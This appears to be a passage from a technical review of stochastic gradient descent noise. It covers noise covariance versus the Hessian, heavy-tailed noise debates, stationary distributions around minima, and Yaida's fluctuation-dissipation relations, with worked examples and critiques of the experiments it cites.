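C is exactly proportional to H on the manifold of minima if the network, with output f(θ, x), can fit every target yᵢ and training adds a new random error ε to each target every time it is used. The error has mean zero and variance σ². The loss for one example is ½(f − yᵢ − ε)², and its gradient is (f − yᵢ − ε)∇f. On the manifold f equals yᵢ, so the gradient is −ε∇f. This has mean zero, and its covariance is σ² times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, which equals H there.

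The Hessian of the squared error is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − yᵢ)∇²f, and on the manifold the second term is zero. Therefore, at every point of the manifold,

C = (σ²/B) H

The identity holds without any assumption about probabilities, and ε need not be Gaussian. The identity also holds for batches drawn without replacement, because the errors of different examples are independent. Even full-batch training has a noise covariance of σ²H/N.

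On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, the noise variance is about eight times as large at the sharp point (4, ¼) as at (1, 1). The noise pushes the weights only perpendicular to the hyperbola. Huang and Deng distinguish this case from a dataset with fixed label errors, where a network that memorizes the errors has zero loss and no noise.

### Noise strength near different minima

Exact fits are impossible when there are more data than weights. Ziyin and colleagues solved this case for linear regression on fresh data, with Gaussian inputs of covariance A and label noise of variance σ². Here A is also the Hessian. Averaged over the stationary distribution, the noise covariance is

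C = (1/B)(σ²A + Tr[AΣ]A + AΣA)

where Σ is the iterate covariance and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is the label-noise identity again. The other two arise because the weights fluctuate around the minimum, which adds prediction errors and hence noise. With A equal to the identity matrix, a batch of one and η = 0.1, the noise variance in each direction is 1.12σ² for one weight and about 2.4σ² for ten. With 18 weights the feedback between noise and fluctuation is so strong that no finite stationary variance exists.

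For nonlinear models with squared error, they start from the fact that an example's gradient has the outer product 2ℓᵢ∇f∇fᵀ. If all examples have about the same loss and the residuals are small, averaging gives about 2L times H. Near a minimum θ* the noise then depends on what kind of minimum it is:

- If the loss is above zero and there is no weight decay, C ≈ (2L/B)H. With fresh label noise, L is σ²/2 on the manifold, and this becomes the identity above.
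- With weight decay of strength λ, C ≈ (2L₀/B)H₀ − (λ²/B)θ*θ*ᵀ, where L₀ and H₀ leave out the weight decay. The extra term appears because the gradient of L₀ does not vanish at the minimum but balances the pull of the weight decay.
- If the loss is zero, C ≈ (1/B)(Tr[HΣ]I − HΣ)H, where I is the identity matrix. The noise comes only from the fluctuations of the weights, and Ziyin and colleagues conclude that in the stationary state these die out wherever H has positive curvature.

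The factor 2L also resolves a problem with units that Zhang and colleagues raise. Doubling a loss function doubles H but quadruples C, so any factor relating the two must scale with the loss. Ziyin and colleagues cite experiments by Mori and colleagues in which the noise was proportional to the training loss in realistic networks, for both squared error and cross-entropy. The assumption C = H/B omits this dependence on the loss, so it implies that SGD can escape from a minimum with zero loss, even though every minibatch gradient there is zero.

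### Whether the noise is heavy-tailed

The covariance fully describes minibatch noise only if the noise is Gaussian. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued that the noise is far from Gaussian. They proposed that it follows an α-stable distribution, which can arise as the limit of sums of many random terms with infinite variance. The tail index α is at most 2, and the distribution is Gaussian when α = 2. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the density falls only like 1/|x|^(α+1), so very large values are fairly common. Solutions of the corresponding SDE have sudden jumps, which would let SGD leave narrow minima however deep they are.

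They estimated α for fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, α was between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fully connected networks and between 1.0 and 1.1 for large enough convolutional networks. Increasing the batch size barely changed the estimates, although the central limit theorem predicts that noise with finite variance becomes more Gaussian as the batch grows.

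The main objection is that they pooled the noise values of all the weights into one list and estimated a single α from it, which treats every weight's noise as a draw from the same distribution. Suppose all the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for 1% of the weights and 0.01 for the rest. Then about 0.6% of the pooled values lie more than five of the pooled list's standard deviations from zero, against fewer than one in a million for a single Gaussian. The pooled list looks heavy-tailed only because the variances are unequal, and a larger batch does not make them equal.

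Xie, Sato and Sugiyama repeated the measurement on MNIST and found heavy tails across weights but nearly Gaussian noise across minibatches. Xie, Tang and colleagues then tested an untrained LeNet on CIFAR-10 images with a batch size of 100, holding its 62,006 weights fixed. Across weights, the gradients passed a power-law test in 81.8% of minibatches and a Gaussian test in 0.3%. Across minibatches, 66.8% of the weights passed the Gaussian test and none passed the power-law test. The tails across weights are heavy because the eigenvalues of C fall steeply.

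Another problem with the estimator, as *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) notes, is that it assumes the data are α-stable and estimates only how heavy the tail is. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) also found light-tailed gradient noise throughout its experiments. Heavy-tailed weights are consistent with this, because finite-variance noise that grows with distance from the minimum can produce them, as *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) proves for one weight.

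The Gaussian description is not exact either. A third of LeNet's weights failed the test, and the pass rate stayed well below 95% even with a batch size of 1,000. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concludes that the noise is neither Gaussian nor α-stable.

Recent measurements on language models have reopened the dispute. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) examined individual weights of a small GPT-style model and found tails heavier than Gaussian. The objection to pooling does not apply to this result, since each weight was examined separately. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated α separately for each weight matrix of a model with 287 million weights. It found α near 2 for the attention matrices and between 1.18 and 1.27 for the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks. These estimates still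 pool the weights within a matrix, so unequal variances could explain part of the gap.

Huang and Deng say the question is actively debated, and cite work that attributes heavy-tailed gradients in language models to word frequencies rather than to SGD. A few words are very common and most are rare. A weight that matters mainly for a rare word would receive almost no gradient from most minibatches and a large one from a few. Its noise would approach a Gaussian only at batch sizes large enough to include that word regularly.

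## The stationary distribution around one minimum

Around a single minimum, the learning rate, the curvature and the noise covariance determine how widely the weights spread. Along one direction, the variance is approximately ηc/(2h), as given above. The covariance of all the weights satisfies a matrix equation, which also has an exact version for steps of finite size. Both versions assume a quadratic loss. The stationary distribution differs when the curvature varies between minibatches or vanishes at the minimum.

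### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck approximation

Place the minimum at θ = 0. Close to it, the gradient is approximately Hθ, and C hardly changes if the weights stay in a small region. The SDE then becomes linear:

dθ = −Hθ dt + (ηC)^½ dW

Its solution is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards the center proportional to the distance from it. From a fixed starting point, the weights at any later time are a sum of Gaussian contributions, so their distribution is Gaussian and only the covariance remains to be found.

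In a short time dt, the drift multiplies θ by I − H dt, which changes the iterate covariance Σ by −(HΣ + ΣH)dt. The diffusion adds ηC dt. In the stationary state the two changes cancel:

HΣ + ΣH = ηC

This is a Lyapunov equation. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, its solution is Σᵢⱼ = ηCᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ), and the diagonal entries are the variances ηc/(2h). The solution requires positive curvature in every direction, because where the curvature is zero, nothing opposes the noise and the variance keeps growing.

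The fluctuations raise the average loss above its minimum by ½Tr(HΣ). Taking the trace of the Lyapunov equation shows that this excess loss equals (η/4)Tr C. In the SDE, the excess loss therefore depends on the total noise, Tr C, but not on the curvature.

### The exact equation for finite steps

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoid continuous time altogether. One SGD step takes θ to (I − ηH)θ − ηε, where ε is fresh noise. The covariance after the step is (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + η²C, and setting this equal to Σ gives

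HΣ + ΣH − ηHΣH = ηC

The noise need not be Gaussian. If C depends on the weights, its average over the stationary distribution takes its place.

The variance along one eigenvector is now ηc/(h(2 − ηh)). *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) derives the same formula by unrolling the updates. The current weight is a sum of past noise terms, each multiplied by a power of b = 1 − ηh, so the variance is the geometric series η²c(1 + b² + b⁴ + …). The exact variance is 2/(2 − ηh) times the SDE's, a ratio that grows without bound as h approaches the stability limit 2/η.

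Take H = diag(1, 10) and η = 0.1. The table gives the variance in each direction for three kinds of noise.

| Noise covariance | h = 1, SDE | h = 1, exact | h = 10, SDE | h = 10, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = cI | 0.05c | 0.053c | 0.005c | 0.01c |
| C = aH | 0.05a | 0.053a | 0.05a | 0.1a |
| C = bH² | 0.05b | 0.053b | 0.5b | 1.0b |

In the sharp direction ηh = 1, so each step erases the previous displacement. The new displacement is the latest gradient noise scaled by η, with variance η²c, and the SDE gives half that variance. For C = aH, the exact excess loss is 0.53a, compared with 0.28a under the SDE, and nearly all of the gap comes from the sharp direction.

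Liu and colleagues checked the one-dimensional formula with 10,000 independent runs of 1,000 steps each, and the measured variance followed the formula up to the divergence at ηh = 2. They also tested linear regression with real minibatch noise, using 1,000 data points and a batch size of 100. Under the assumption C = H/B, the discrete formula predicted the variance much more accurately than the SDE but slightly overestimated it, which they attribute to the assumption.

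With heavy-ball momentum the exact equation becomes

(1 − β)(HΣ + ΣH) − η(1 + β²)/(1 − β²) · HΣH + ηβ/(1 − β²) · (H²Σ + ΣH²) = ηC

If C and H share their eigenvectors, the variance in each direction is

ηc / [(1 − β) h (2 − ηh/(1 + β))]

In the example with C = cI, setting β = 0.9 raises the variance to 0.51c in the flat direction and 0.068c in the sharp one. The flat-direction variance is about ten times its value without momentum, matching the factor 1/(1 − β), while the sharp-direction variance is about seven times its value without momentum. Momentum also raises the stability limit from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. In a test at ηh = 2.75, the variance diverged as β fell towards 0.375, where the formula breaks down.

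For Gaussian noise, the effective potential is ½θᵀΣ⁻¹θ plus a constant. With C = cI this equals (1/(ηc)) θᵀ(H − (η/2)H²)θ, so the potential is flatter than the loss in sharp directions. The minus sign on the H² term follows from the exact covariance that Liu and colleagues derive, and it fits the wider fluctuations, but they write the term with a plus sign and interpret it as extra weight decay. With C = aH and small steps, the potential is ‖θ‖²/(ηa), which rises equally in all directions, so the distribution of the weights does not reflect the shape of the loss.

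Both matrix equations determine the covariance, but not the rest of the distribution. In the problem with targets −1 and +1, the stationary distribution is uniform at η = ½. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (Seo, 2026) explains why it becomes Gaussian as η shrinks. The weights retain the effect of roughly the last 1/η steps. Each step adds a kick of size η, so their sum has a standard deviation of order √(1/η) · η = √η, and a sum of many small kicks is nearly Gaussian.

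### Sampling from a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about a model's weights θ with a probability distribution, the posterior. The posterior is proportional to the prior probability of θ times the probability that the model assigns to the data. Sampling from it usually takes a lot of computation. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposed using SGD with a constant learning rate as an approximate sampler that needs less computation.

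If L is minus the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, divided by the number of examples N, then the posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)). Near a minimum it is Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/N. SGD's stationary distribution is also Gaussian in the SDE approximation, with the same mean. Mandt and colleagues chose the learning rate that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With d weights it equals, up to terms that do not depend on η,

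½(N Tr(HΣ) − log det Σ) = ½(½ηN Tr C − d log η) + constant

Setting the derivative to zero gives

η* = 2d/(N Tr C)

At this rate SGD's excess loss is d/(2N), exactly the posterior's average excess loss. Tuning η matches the overall size of the fluctuations but cannot correct their shape. With C = cI, the SDE's covariance is (ηc/2)H⁻¹, which matches the posterior's exactly at this rate. With C = aH and H = diag(1, 10), the best learning rate gives a variance of 0.18/N in both directions, while the posterior has 1/N in the flat direction and 0.1/N in the sharp one. SGD would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty in the flat direction.

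Within the SDE approximation, replacing η with the matrix (2/N)C⁻¹ makes the stationary distribution equal to the posterior. This requires inverting a matrix with d² entries, which is impractical for large models. Keeping only the diagonal takes less computation and gives each weight its own learning rate, much as adaptive optimizers do. Momentum changes the size of the covariance but not its shape, so many combinations of η, β and B give the same stationary distribution.

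The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- The minibatch noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance is constant in the region that SGD visits.
- The steps are small enough for the SDE to hold.
- The loss is quadratic in that region, with positive curvature in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues defended the last assumption by noting that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. In linear regression on a wine-quality dataset, the measured covariance of the SGD iterates closely matched the prediction. That test used a convex model with one minimum, so it does not establish that the method works for neural networks, whose Hessians have many eigenvalues at or near zero. Liu and colleagues replaced the third assumption with their exact covariance, for noise proportional to H. The best learning rate then solves a nonlinear equation, which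 reduces to η* when ηh is small.

### Fluctuations in trained networks

When C is proportional to H, the SDE gives the weights the same variance in every direction. Kühn and Rosenow cite experiments in which Kunin and colleagues found this equal variance. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), Feng and Tu found instead that the weights vary more in sharper directions.

Feng and Tu trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, with a batch size of 50 and η = 0.1. After the loss levelled off, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for 10 epochs and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these weights varied most. The weights drifted steadily along the first direction and moved randomly along the others. Feng and Tu measured the flatness F of each direction as the width of the interval in which the loss stays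 below e ≈ 2.72 times its value at the solution. Along the random directions, the variance of the weights was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴.

Curvature is proportional to 1/F² in their fits, so the variance is proportional to h². Variance increases with curvature when the noise grows faster than the curvature. If c is proportional to h^γ, the stationary variance ηc/(2h) is proportional to h^(γ−1), as the last row of the table shows for γ = 2. A variance proportional to h² would need γ = 3, but the measurements on small networks described earlier gave γ between about 1 and 1.5, and about 1.2 for a fully connected MNIST network with cross-entropy loss. With γ = 1.2, the variance would grow only like h^0.2, so this mechanism explains the direction of Feng and Tu's result but not its strength.

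Feng and Tu's own theory leaves out the pull towards the minimum. They argue that the pull takes effect slowly when the loss is small, so the weights only diffuse during the recording and their variance is proportional to c rather than c/h. With random minibatch losses as the source of the noise, they obtained a variance proportional to F⁻², and so to h. They attribute the remaining gap to the simplifications in their theory. The argument applies only to directions with h below about 0.001, because a direction with curvature h relaxes after about 1/(ηh) steps and the recording lasted about 12,000 steps.

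Reshuffling is another possible explanation. Over an epoch of K steps the gradient errors nearly cancel, so in a flat direction the weight ends each epoch almost where it began. After j steps of the epoch its variance is η²c · j(K − j)/(K − 1), which averages to about η²cK/6. When c is proportional to h, so is this variance. In sharp directions, gradient descent brings the weight back towards the minimum within a fraction of an epoch, so the cancellation hardly matters and the usual formula holds. Without momentum, the two formulas give the same variance at h ≈ 3/(ηK), which is 0.03 for η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps per epoch.

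Kühn and Rosenow derived this two-part pattern, including momentum, and confirmed it in a LeNet along the 5,000 sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian. Accounting for the smaller variance in flat directions reduced the predicted loss fluctuations by 62%. They argue that principal component analysis distorted Feng and Tu's result by producing large artifacts from a finite recording. The method chooses its directions from the same short trajectory it uses to measure variance, so chance movements can look like real differences. Their criticism weakens the case for the exponent of 4, but below the crossover their own theory also gives larger fluctuations in sharper directions.

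*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) found unequal fluctuations even in a single linear layer, except when there are far more training examples than weights.

### Random curvature and heavy tails

The calculations so far assume fixed curvature and additive noise. In linear regression the curvature varies between minibatches, which makes the fluctuations larger. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with covariance diag(1, 10), the labels have noise variance σ², η = 0.1 and B = 10. The exact solution by Ziyin and colleagues gives variances of 0.060a and 0.126a, where a = σ²/B. The table's values of 0.053a and 0.1a include only the label noise and are about 12% and 20% too low.

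Random curvature can also give the distribution heavy tails. In the one-weight update with random curvature, θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηhₖ)θₖ − ηaₖ, the added noise aₖ is negligible far from the minimum, so a step multiplies θ by roughly 1 − ηhₖ. Most steps shrink θ, but a minibatch with curvature above 2/η enlarges it, and a run of such minibatches carries it far from the minimum.

Suppose the stationary probability of |θ| > t falls like t^−α for large t. After one more step, that probability is the average of (t/|1 − ηh|)^−α over the random curvature h. The distribution is stationary only if this equals t^−α, which requires

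⟨|1 − ηh|^α⟩ = 1

The positive solution α is the tail exponent, so the average of |θ|ˢ is finite for s < α and infinite for s ≥ α. A stationary distribution exists if log|1 − ηh| is negative on average.

For α = 2, expanding the square gives ηΓ = h(2 − ηh), where h is now the mean curvature and Γ its variance. This is the threshold above which the variance of SGD diverged in the discrete Fokker–Planck analysis. For a single weight with standard Gaussian inputs and a batch of one, the mean curvature is 1 and its variance is 2, so the threshold is η = ⅔. *Gaussian Limits for SGD Without Stationary Moments* (Li and Wu, 2026) gives the exact variance for this problem, ησ²/(2 − 3η), which becomes infinite at that threshold. At η = ½ the tail exponent is about 2.9, so the variance is finite but the fourth moment is not. At η = 0.1 the exponent is about 17, and the heavy tail has almost no practical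 effect.

More weights make the tails heavier. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved the equation's counterpart for linear regression with any number of weights d. For Gaussian inputs of variance s² in each direction, the stationary variance is infinite once

η ≥ 2B/(s²(d + B + 1))

With s = 1, d = 100 and a batch of one, the threshold is about 0.02, and with a batch of 100 it is about 1. The tail exponent falls as the learning rate or the number of weights rises, and it rises with the batch size. The data here have light tails, and the heavy tails come entirely from multiplying by random curvature, so they do not depend on the disputed claim that the gradient noise is heavy-tailed.

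In simulations with 100 weights, learning rates from 0.02 to 0.2 and batch sizes from 1 to 20, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues estimated the exponent from 1,600 runs per setting. The estimates closely followed the ratio η/B and fell below 1 at the largest ratios. With RMSprop they stayed near 2, the Gaussian value. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also fitted exponents to fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they treated all the weights in a layer as draws from one distribution, so unequal variances within a layer could again look like heavy tails.

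### Exact results for least squares

Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed the SDE for linear regression on a finite dataset, with the noise covariance that varies with the weights. The outcome depends on whether the model can fit the data exactly. If it can, the noise vanishes at every exact fit, and the weights converge to the one closest to the starting point. If it cannot, the SDE has a unique stationary distribution. Its mean is the least-squares solution θ*, and its spread satisfies

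⟨‖θ − θ*‖²⟩ ≤ ηRL(θ*)/(μ(1 − ηR))

where R is an upper bound on the squared length of the inputs and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The result holds for η < 1/(3R).

They also proved that for datasets with at least twice as many examples as weights, sufficiently high moments of the SDE's stationary distribution are infinite, however small η is. Since η is below 1/(3R), no single example can enlarge the distance along its own input, so the tail equation has no solution and SGD has finite moments of every order. The two differ because Brownian motion occasionally produces a multiplier of any size, while a finite dataset contains only finitely many.

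Li and Wu showed that a stationary distribution can have infinite variance and still be close to Gaussian in the bulk. They studied one weight with standard Gaussian inputs, where each step reuses the previous input with probability ρ. An extreme input can then persist for many steps and multiply the error each time. For any ρ strictly between 0 and 1 and any η below ⅔, every moment of the stationary distribution is infinite, even the average distance from the minimum. Yet as η shrinks, the distribution approaches the same Gaussian as for independent inputs, with variance ησ²/2. If the label noise is also Gaussian, the two distributions differ in the probability of any event by at most about 0.36η, which is 0.4% at η = 0.01. A variance measured from a long run could therefore be badly misleading.

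### Minima flatter than quadratic

The formula ηc/(2h) for the variance diverges as the curvature h goes to zero, but the actual variance stays finite if the loss still rises at a higher order. If the loss grows like |θ|^m/m with m > 2, its slope is |θ|^(m−1). From a distance r, the gradient then takes about r^(2−m)/η steps to bring the weight back to the minimum, and during those steps the noise adds a variance of about ηc · r^(2−m). Setting this equal to r² gives a typical spread of r ≈ (ηc)^(1/m). For a quartic minimum (m = 4), reducing η tenfold narrows the distribution by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 3.2 for a quadratic one.

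The SDE also gives the shape of the stationary distribution. In one dimension with constant noise variance c, the density is proportional to exp(−2L(θ)/(ηc)). For L = θ⁴/4, it is proportional to exp(−θ⁴/(2ηc)), which has a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian. At η = 0.01 and c = 1, its standard deviation is about 0.22, compared with 0.07 for a quadratic minimum with curvature h = 1.

Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, proved the scaling and the limiting shape for convex losses in any number of dimensions, including when successive noise terms depend on one another. For each small enough step size, SGD has a unique stationary distribution, and each step shrinks the distance to it to at most 1 − qη^(m−1) times its previous value, for some constant q. For quartic minima, this guarantees convergence within order η⁻³ steps. The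 balance above suggests that a typical run needs only about η^(−3/2) steps, still more than the 1/η steps for a quadratic minimum.

Their main numerical example uses SGD to estimate a median when few data points lie near it, which makes the loss flat there. They calculated the stationary distribution exactly on a grid of possible values. The spread scaled as η^(1/m), and for m = 4 the rescaled density approached exp(−2z⁴), as predicted. The theorem does not cover this example because the gradient has jumps, so the scaling seems to hold somewhat more widely than they proved.

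If different directions have different exponents, their fluctuations have different scales. A quartic direction then dominates at small η, because its spread is of order η^(1/4), compared with √η for a quadratic direction. At η = 0.0001, the quartic spread is ten times larger, up to constants. In a direction along which the loss is constant, the gradient has no component, so any noise that acts along it makes the weights wander without a stationary distribution.

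## Exact relations at stationarity, and whether training becomes stationary

The covariance formulas for a single minimum assume a quadratic loss. Yaida derived other properties of a stationary state without that assumption, using only the definition of stationarity. If an SGD step leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, it also leaves the average of any function of the weights unchanged. Every term in the resulting equations can be measured during training, so they also offer a way to check whether training has become stationary.

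### Averages that one step cannot change

Let ⟨·⟩ be the average over the stationary distribution and over minibatches. For any function O of the weights,

⟨O(θ − ηg)⟩ = ⟨O(θ)⟩

The noise can have any shape, the loss need not be convex, and η need not be small. The derivations below also assume that SGD draws each minibatch independently of the earlier ones, so g equals ∇L on average at every θ.

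Choosing O = θ gives ⟨∇L⟩ = 0. Choosing the squared length of the weight vector gives

‖θ − ηg‖² = ‖θ‖² − 2ηθ·g + η²‖g‖²

The left-hand side has the same average as ‖θ‖², so the last two terms must cancel on average. At fixed weights ‖g‖² averages to Tr M, and therefore

⟨θ·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨Tr M⟩

This is Yaida's first fluctuation-dissipation relation, called the norm relation below. The random steps lengthen the weight vector, descent on the loss shortens it, and in a stationary state the two effects balance. Because ⟨∇L⟩ = 0, the relation holds for any choice of origin for θ.

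For one weight with L = ½hθ² and noise variance c, the relation becomes h⟨θ²⟩ = (η/2)(c + h²⟨θ²⟩), so ⟨θ²⟩ = ηc/(h(2 − ηh)), the exact variance found earlier. Using the products θᵢθⱼ instead of the squared length gives the full matrix equation for Σ. The weight-norm balance that Li, Malladi and Arora used for networks with normalization layers is another special case, because only weight decay contributes to θ·∇L in those networks. With heavy-ball momentum, the right-hand side becomes (1 + β)⟨‖v‖²⟩/(2η), where v is the velocity.

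### Tests of the norm relation

Yaida tested the relation on two image classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, a batch size of 100 and a weight decay of 0.01. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on MNIST with plain SGD. The other was a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum 0.9. After 100 epochs at η = 0.1, training continued at a series of smaller learning rates, down to 0.003 on MNIST and 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, for 200 to 1,000 epochs each.

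Yaida recorded θ·g and (η/2)‖g‖², or its momentum counterpart, at every step and plotted running averages that left out the first half of each run. The two averages converged to each other at every learning rate, but took longer at the smaller ones.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding up the expansion of ‖θ − ηg‖² over n consecutive steps of plain SGD gives, for the averages over those steps,

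average of θ·g − average of (η/2)‖g‖² = (‖θ_start‖² − ‖θ_end‖²)/(2ηn)

This follows from algebra alone, so it holds in every run, stationary or not. The two curves meet once the length of the weight vector changes slowly enough, regardless of how the weights otherwise change.

The same identity explains why the test worked even though Yaida's code reshuffled the data each epoch, which violates the assumption of independent batches. The recorded quantity uses the minibatch gradient, not the full gradient. When the data is reshuffled in the problem with targets −1 and +1 and η = 0.1, both recorded averages equal 0.055, while θ·∇L, which uses the full gradient, averages 0.005.

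Yaida warns that the relations are necessary for stationarity but not sufficient. In the two-target problem with independent draws and η = ½, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance ⅓ satisfies the norm relation exactly, but a single step lowers the average of θ⁴ from 0.33 to 0.21, so the Gaussian is not stationary. The stationary distribution is uniform, with an average θ⁴ of 0.20.

A real network can pass the test while its weights are still diffusing. If they diffuse freely along a flat direction in which the gradient noise has variance c, each step adds η²c to ‖θ‖² on average, and the relative gap between the two curves is only c/Tr M. A check with a 1% tolerance therefore cannot detect the diffusion if all the flat directions together carry less than 1% of the noise. This case is realistic because the eigenvalues of C fall steeply.

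Linear models allow a more demanding test, which compares whole matrices instead of single numbers. Han, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Fluctuation-dissipation Type Theorem in Stochastic Linear Learning*, derived the Lyapunov equation from an SDE. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, the two sides of the equation were closely proportional. They report that their formula does not match Yaida's and suspect that several such theorems exist. A simpler explanation is that the two formulas use different noise matrices. For small steps, Yaida's matrix relation has the same form as theirs if the noise matrix is the covariance of the whole minibatch gradient. Han and colleagues estimated their noise matrix from the product of inputs and targets alone, which leaves out the fluctuations of the model's predictions.

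### A learning-rate schedule

Practitioners usually lower the learning rate when the loss stops improving, often at times fixed in advance. Yaida's schedule uses the norm relation to decide when to lower it. At the end of each epoch, it compares the two running averages, and if they agree to within 1%, it cuts η by 10% and resets the averages.

With plain SGD on both datasets, this schedule eventually reached about the same accuracy as a preset one that cut η tenfold every 100 epochs, and it outperformed AMSGrad, a variant of Adam. On CIFAR-10, the schedule's accuracy rose more slowly at first. A tolerance of 10% with cuts of 30% sped up early training but lowered the final test accuracy. The schedule can work without full stationarity because it only needs a signal that further training at the current η brings little improvement.

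### The loss relation

Applying the same argument to L itself, and expanding L(θ − ηg) in powers of η, gives Yaida's second relation:

⟨‖∇L‖²⟩ = (η/2)⟨Tr(HM)⟩ − terms of order η²

The omitted terms involve third and higher derivatives of L, so they vanish for a quadratic loss. At each step, the slope lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖² on average, and the curvature raises it by (η²/2)Tr(HM) because a random step on an upward-curving surface goes uphill on average.

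At small η, the average squared gradient plotted against η should be a straight line through the origin with slope ½Tr(HM). The slope therefore measures curvature along the noisy directions without computing a Hessian. A bend in the line means the curvature or the noise changes within the region the weights visit. For the MNIST network, the line was straight up to about η = 0.01. For the CIFAR-10 network, it was already bent near 0.001, so a quadratic loss with constant noise describes that network only at very small learning rates.

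Reshuffling affects this test more than the other one, because Yaida computed the full gradient only at the end of each epoch, when the errors from that epoch have just cancelled. In the two-target problem at η = 0.1, the squared gradient averages 0.0003 at the end of an epoch, compared with 0.053 for independent batches. The effect should be much smaller in sharp directions, where the influence of an epoch's early steps decays quickly, but the measured curves may still be too low.

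Yaida's networks also used rectified linear units, whose output has a kink where the unit switches on. Itin (2026) showed in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* that steps across these kinks can change the average loss by an amount of order η², as large as the Hessian term. The Hessian that standard software computes omits this contribution. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the kinks accounted for most of the difference between the actual change in loss and the quadratic estimate.

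Itin also gives a version of the relation that does not require stationarity. For plain SGD without weight decay it is

⟨‖∇L‖²⟩ = (η/2)⟨Tr(HM)⟩ + (r − ΔL)/η

Here the averages run over any stretch of training, ΔL is the average change in loss per step, and r is the part of that change the quadratic expansion does not capture. A slow drift in the loss appears as a measurable term. Itin tested the relation, with weight decay included, on small networks with four hidden units that learned from fresh data generated by a fixed network. The squared gradient exceeded (η/2)Tr(HC), the value the SDE suggests, by 16% to 80%, but came within about 1% of (η/2)Tr(HM), which supports Yaida's choice of M over C.

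### Weights that grow, and more than one stationary state

Some training problems have no stationary distribution. Yaida's example is cross-entropy loss without weight decay on data that the model can classify perfectly. Scaling up the weights always makes the correct answers more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. With one weight, one example and loss log(1 + e^−θ), training from θ = 0 at η = 0.1 brings θ to about 6.9 after 10,000 steps and 11.5 after a million. The norm relation cannot hold here, because θ·∇L is negative and Tr M is positive.

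Weight decay stops the growth. With λ = 0.01, the weight in this example settles at about 3.4. Weight decay also adds a curvature of λ to every direction, including the flat ones, so the effect of SGD's earlier position along a flat direction decays over about 1/(ηλ) steps. For Yaida's MNIST network, with λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, this is 1,000 steps, or less than two epochs. With λ = 0.0001 it would be 100,000 steps, and ten million if the learning rate then fell to 0.001. His tests were therefore a favorable case for stationarity.

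At small learning rates, Yaida expects separate stationary distributions, or "ponds" of probability, around different minima. These ponds merge as η rises and split again as it falls. Both relations hold within each pond and for any mixture of ponds, so they cannot be used to tell which pond a run is in or whether it could leave.

*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that we cannot generally expect the weights to have a unique long-run distribution, and that averages over two runs from different starting points may differ however long the runs last. It proposes tracking the learned function instead, because some quantities computed from the function can converge in distribution regardless of the starting point. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

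### Spreading along nearly flat directions

Even near a single minimum, directions differ greatly in how fast they settle. Ignashin and colleagues calculated how the variance grows when many runs start from the same point. In a direction with curvature h, noise variance c and a variance Γ of the curvature between minibatches, the variance after n steps is

Vₙ = η²c(1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b), where b = (1 − ηh)² + η²Γ

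For roughly the first 1/(2ηh) steps, the variance is close to η²cn, so it grows linearly, as in an ordinary random walk (in anomalous diffusion, it would grow as some other power of time). In sharp directions, the variance then levels off, at about the same value in all of them if c is proportional to h. Where h is practically zero, the variance keeps growing.

The prediction was tested on two networks small enough for an exact Hessian: a 386-weight classifier on MNIST and a 960-weight language model that learned to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. In both, most Hessian eigenvalues were close to zero or slightly negative, while the largest was about 6 for the classifier and 217 for the language model. For each network, many runs started from the same trained point, with 1,000 runs for the MNIST network. The variance leveled off in the sharp directions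 but was still growing in the nearly flat ones when the runs ended. The predicted profile across directions matched the measured one in shape but not in overall size.

The finding that flat directions were still spreading holds only for runs of this length. Over 1,000 steps at η = 0.001, the learning rate of the language-model test, every direction with a curvature below about 0.5 would still be spreading, even if it settled later. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish directions that never become stationary from directions that become stationary slowly. This distinction may hardly matter for a training run of fixed length, because the weights have not reached the long-run distribution in either case.

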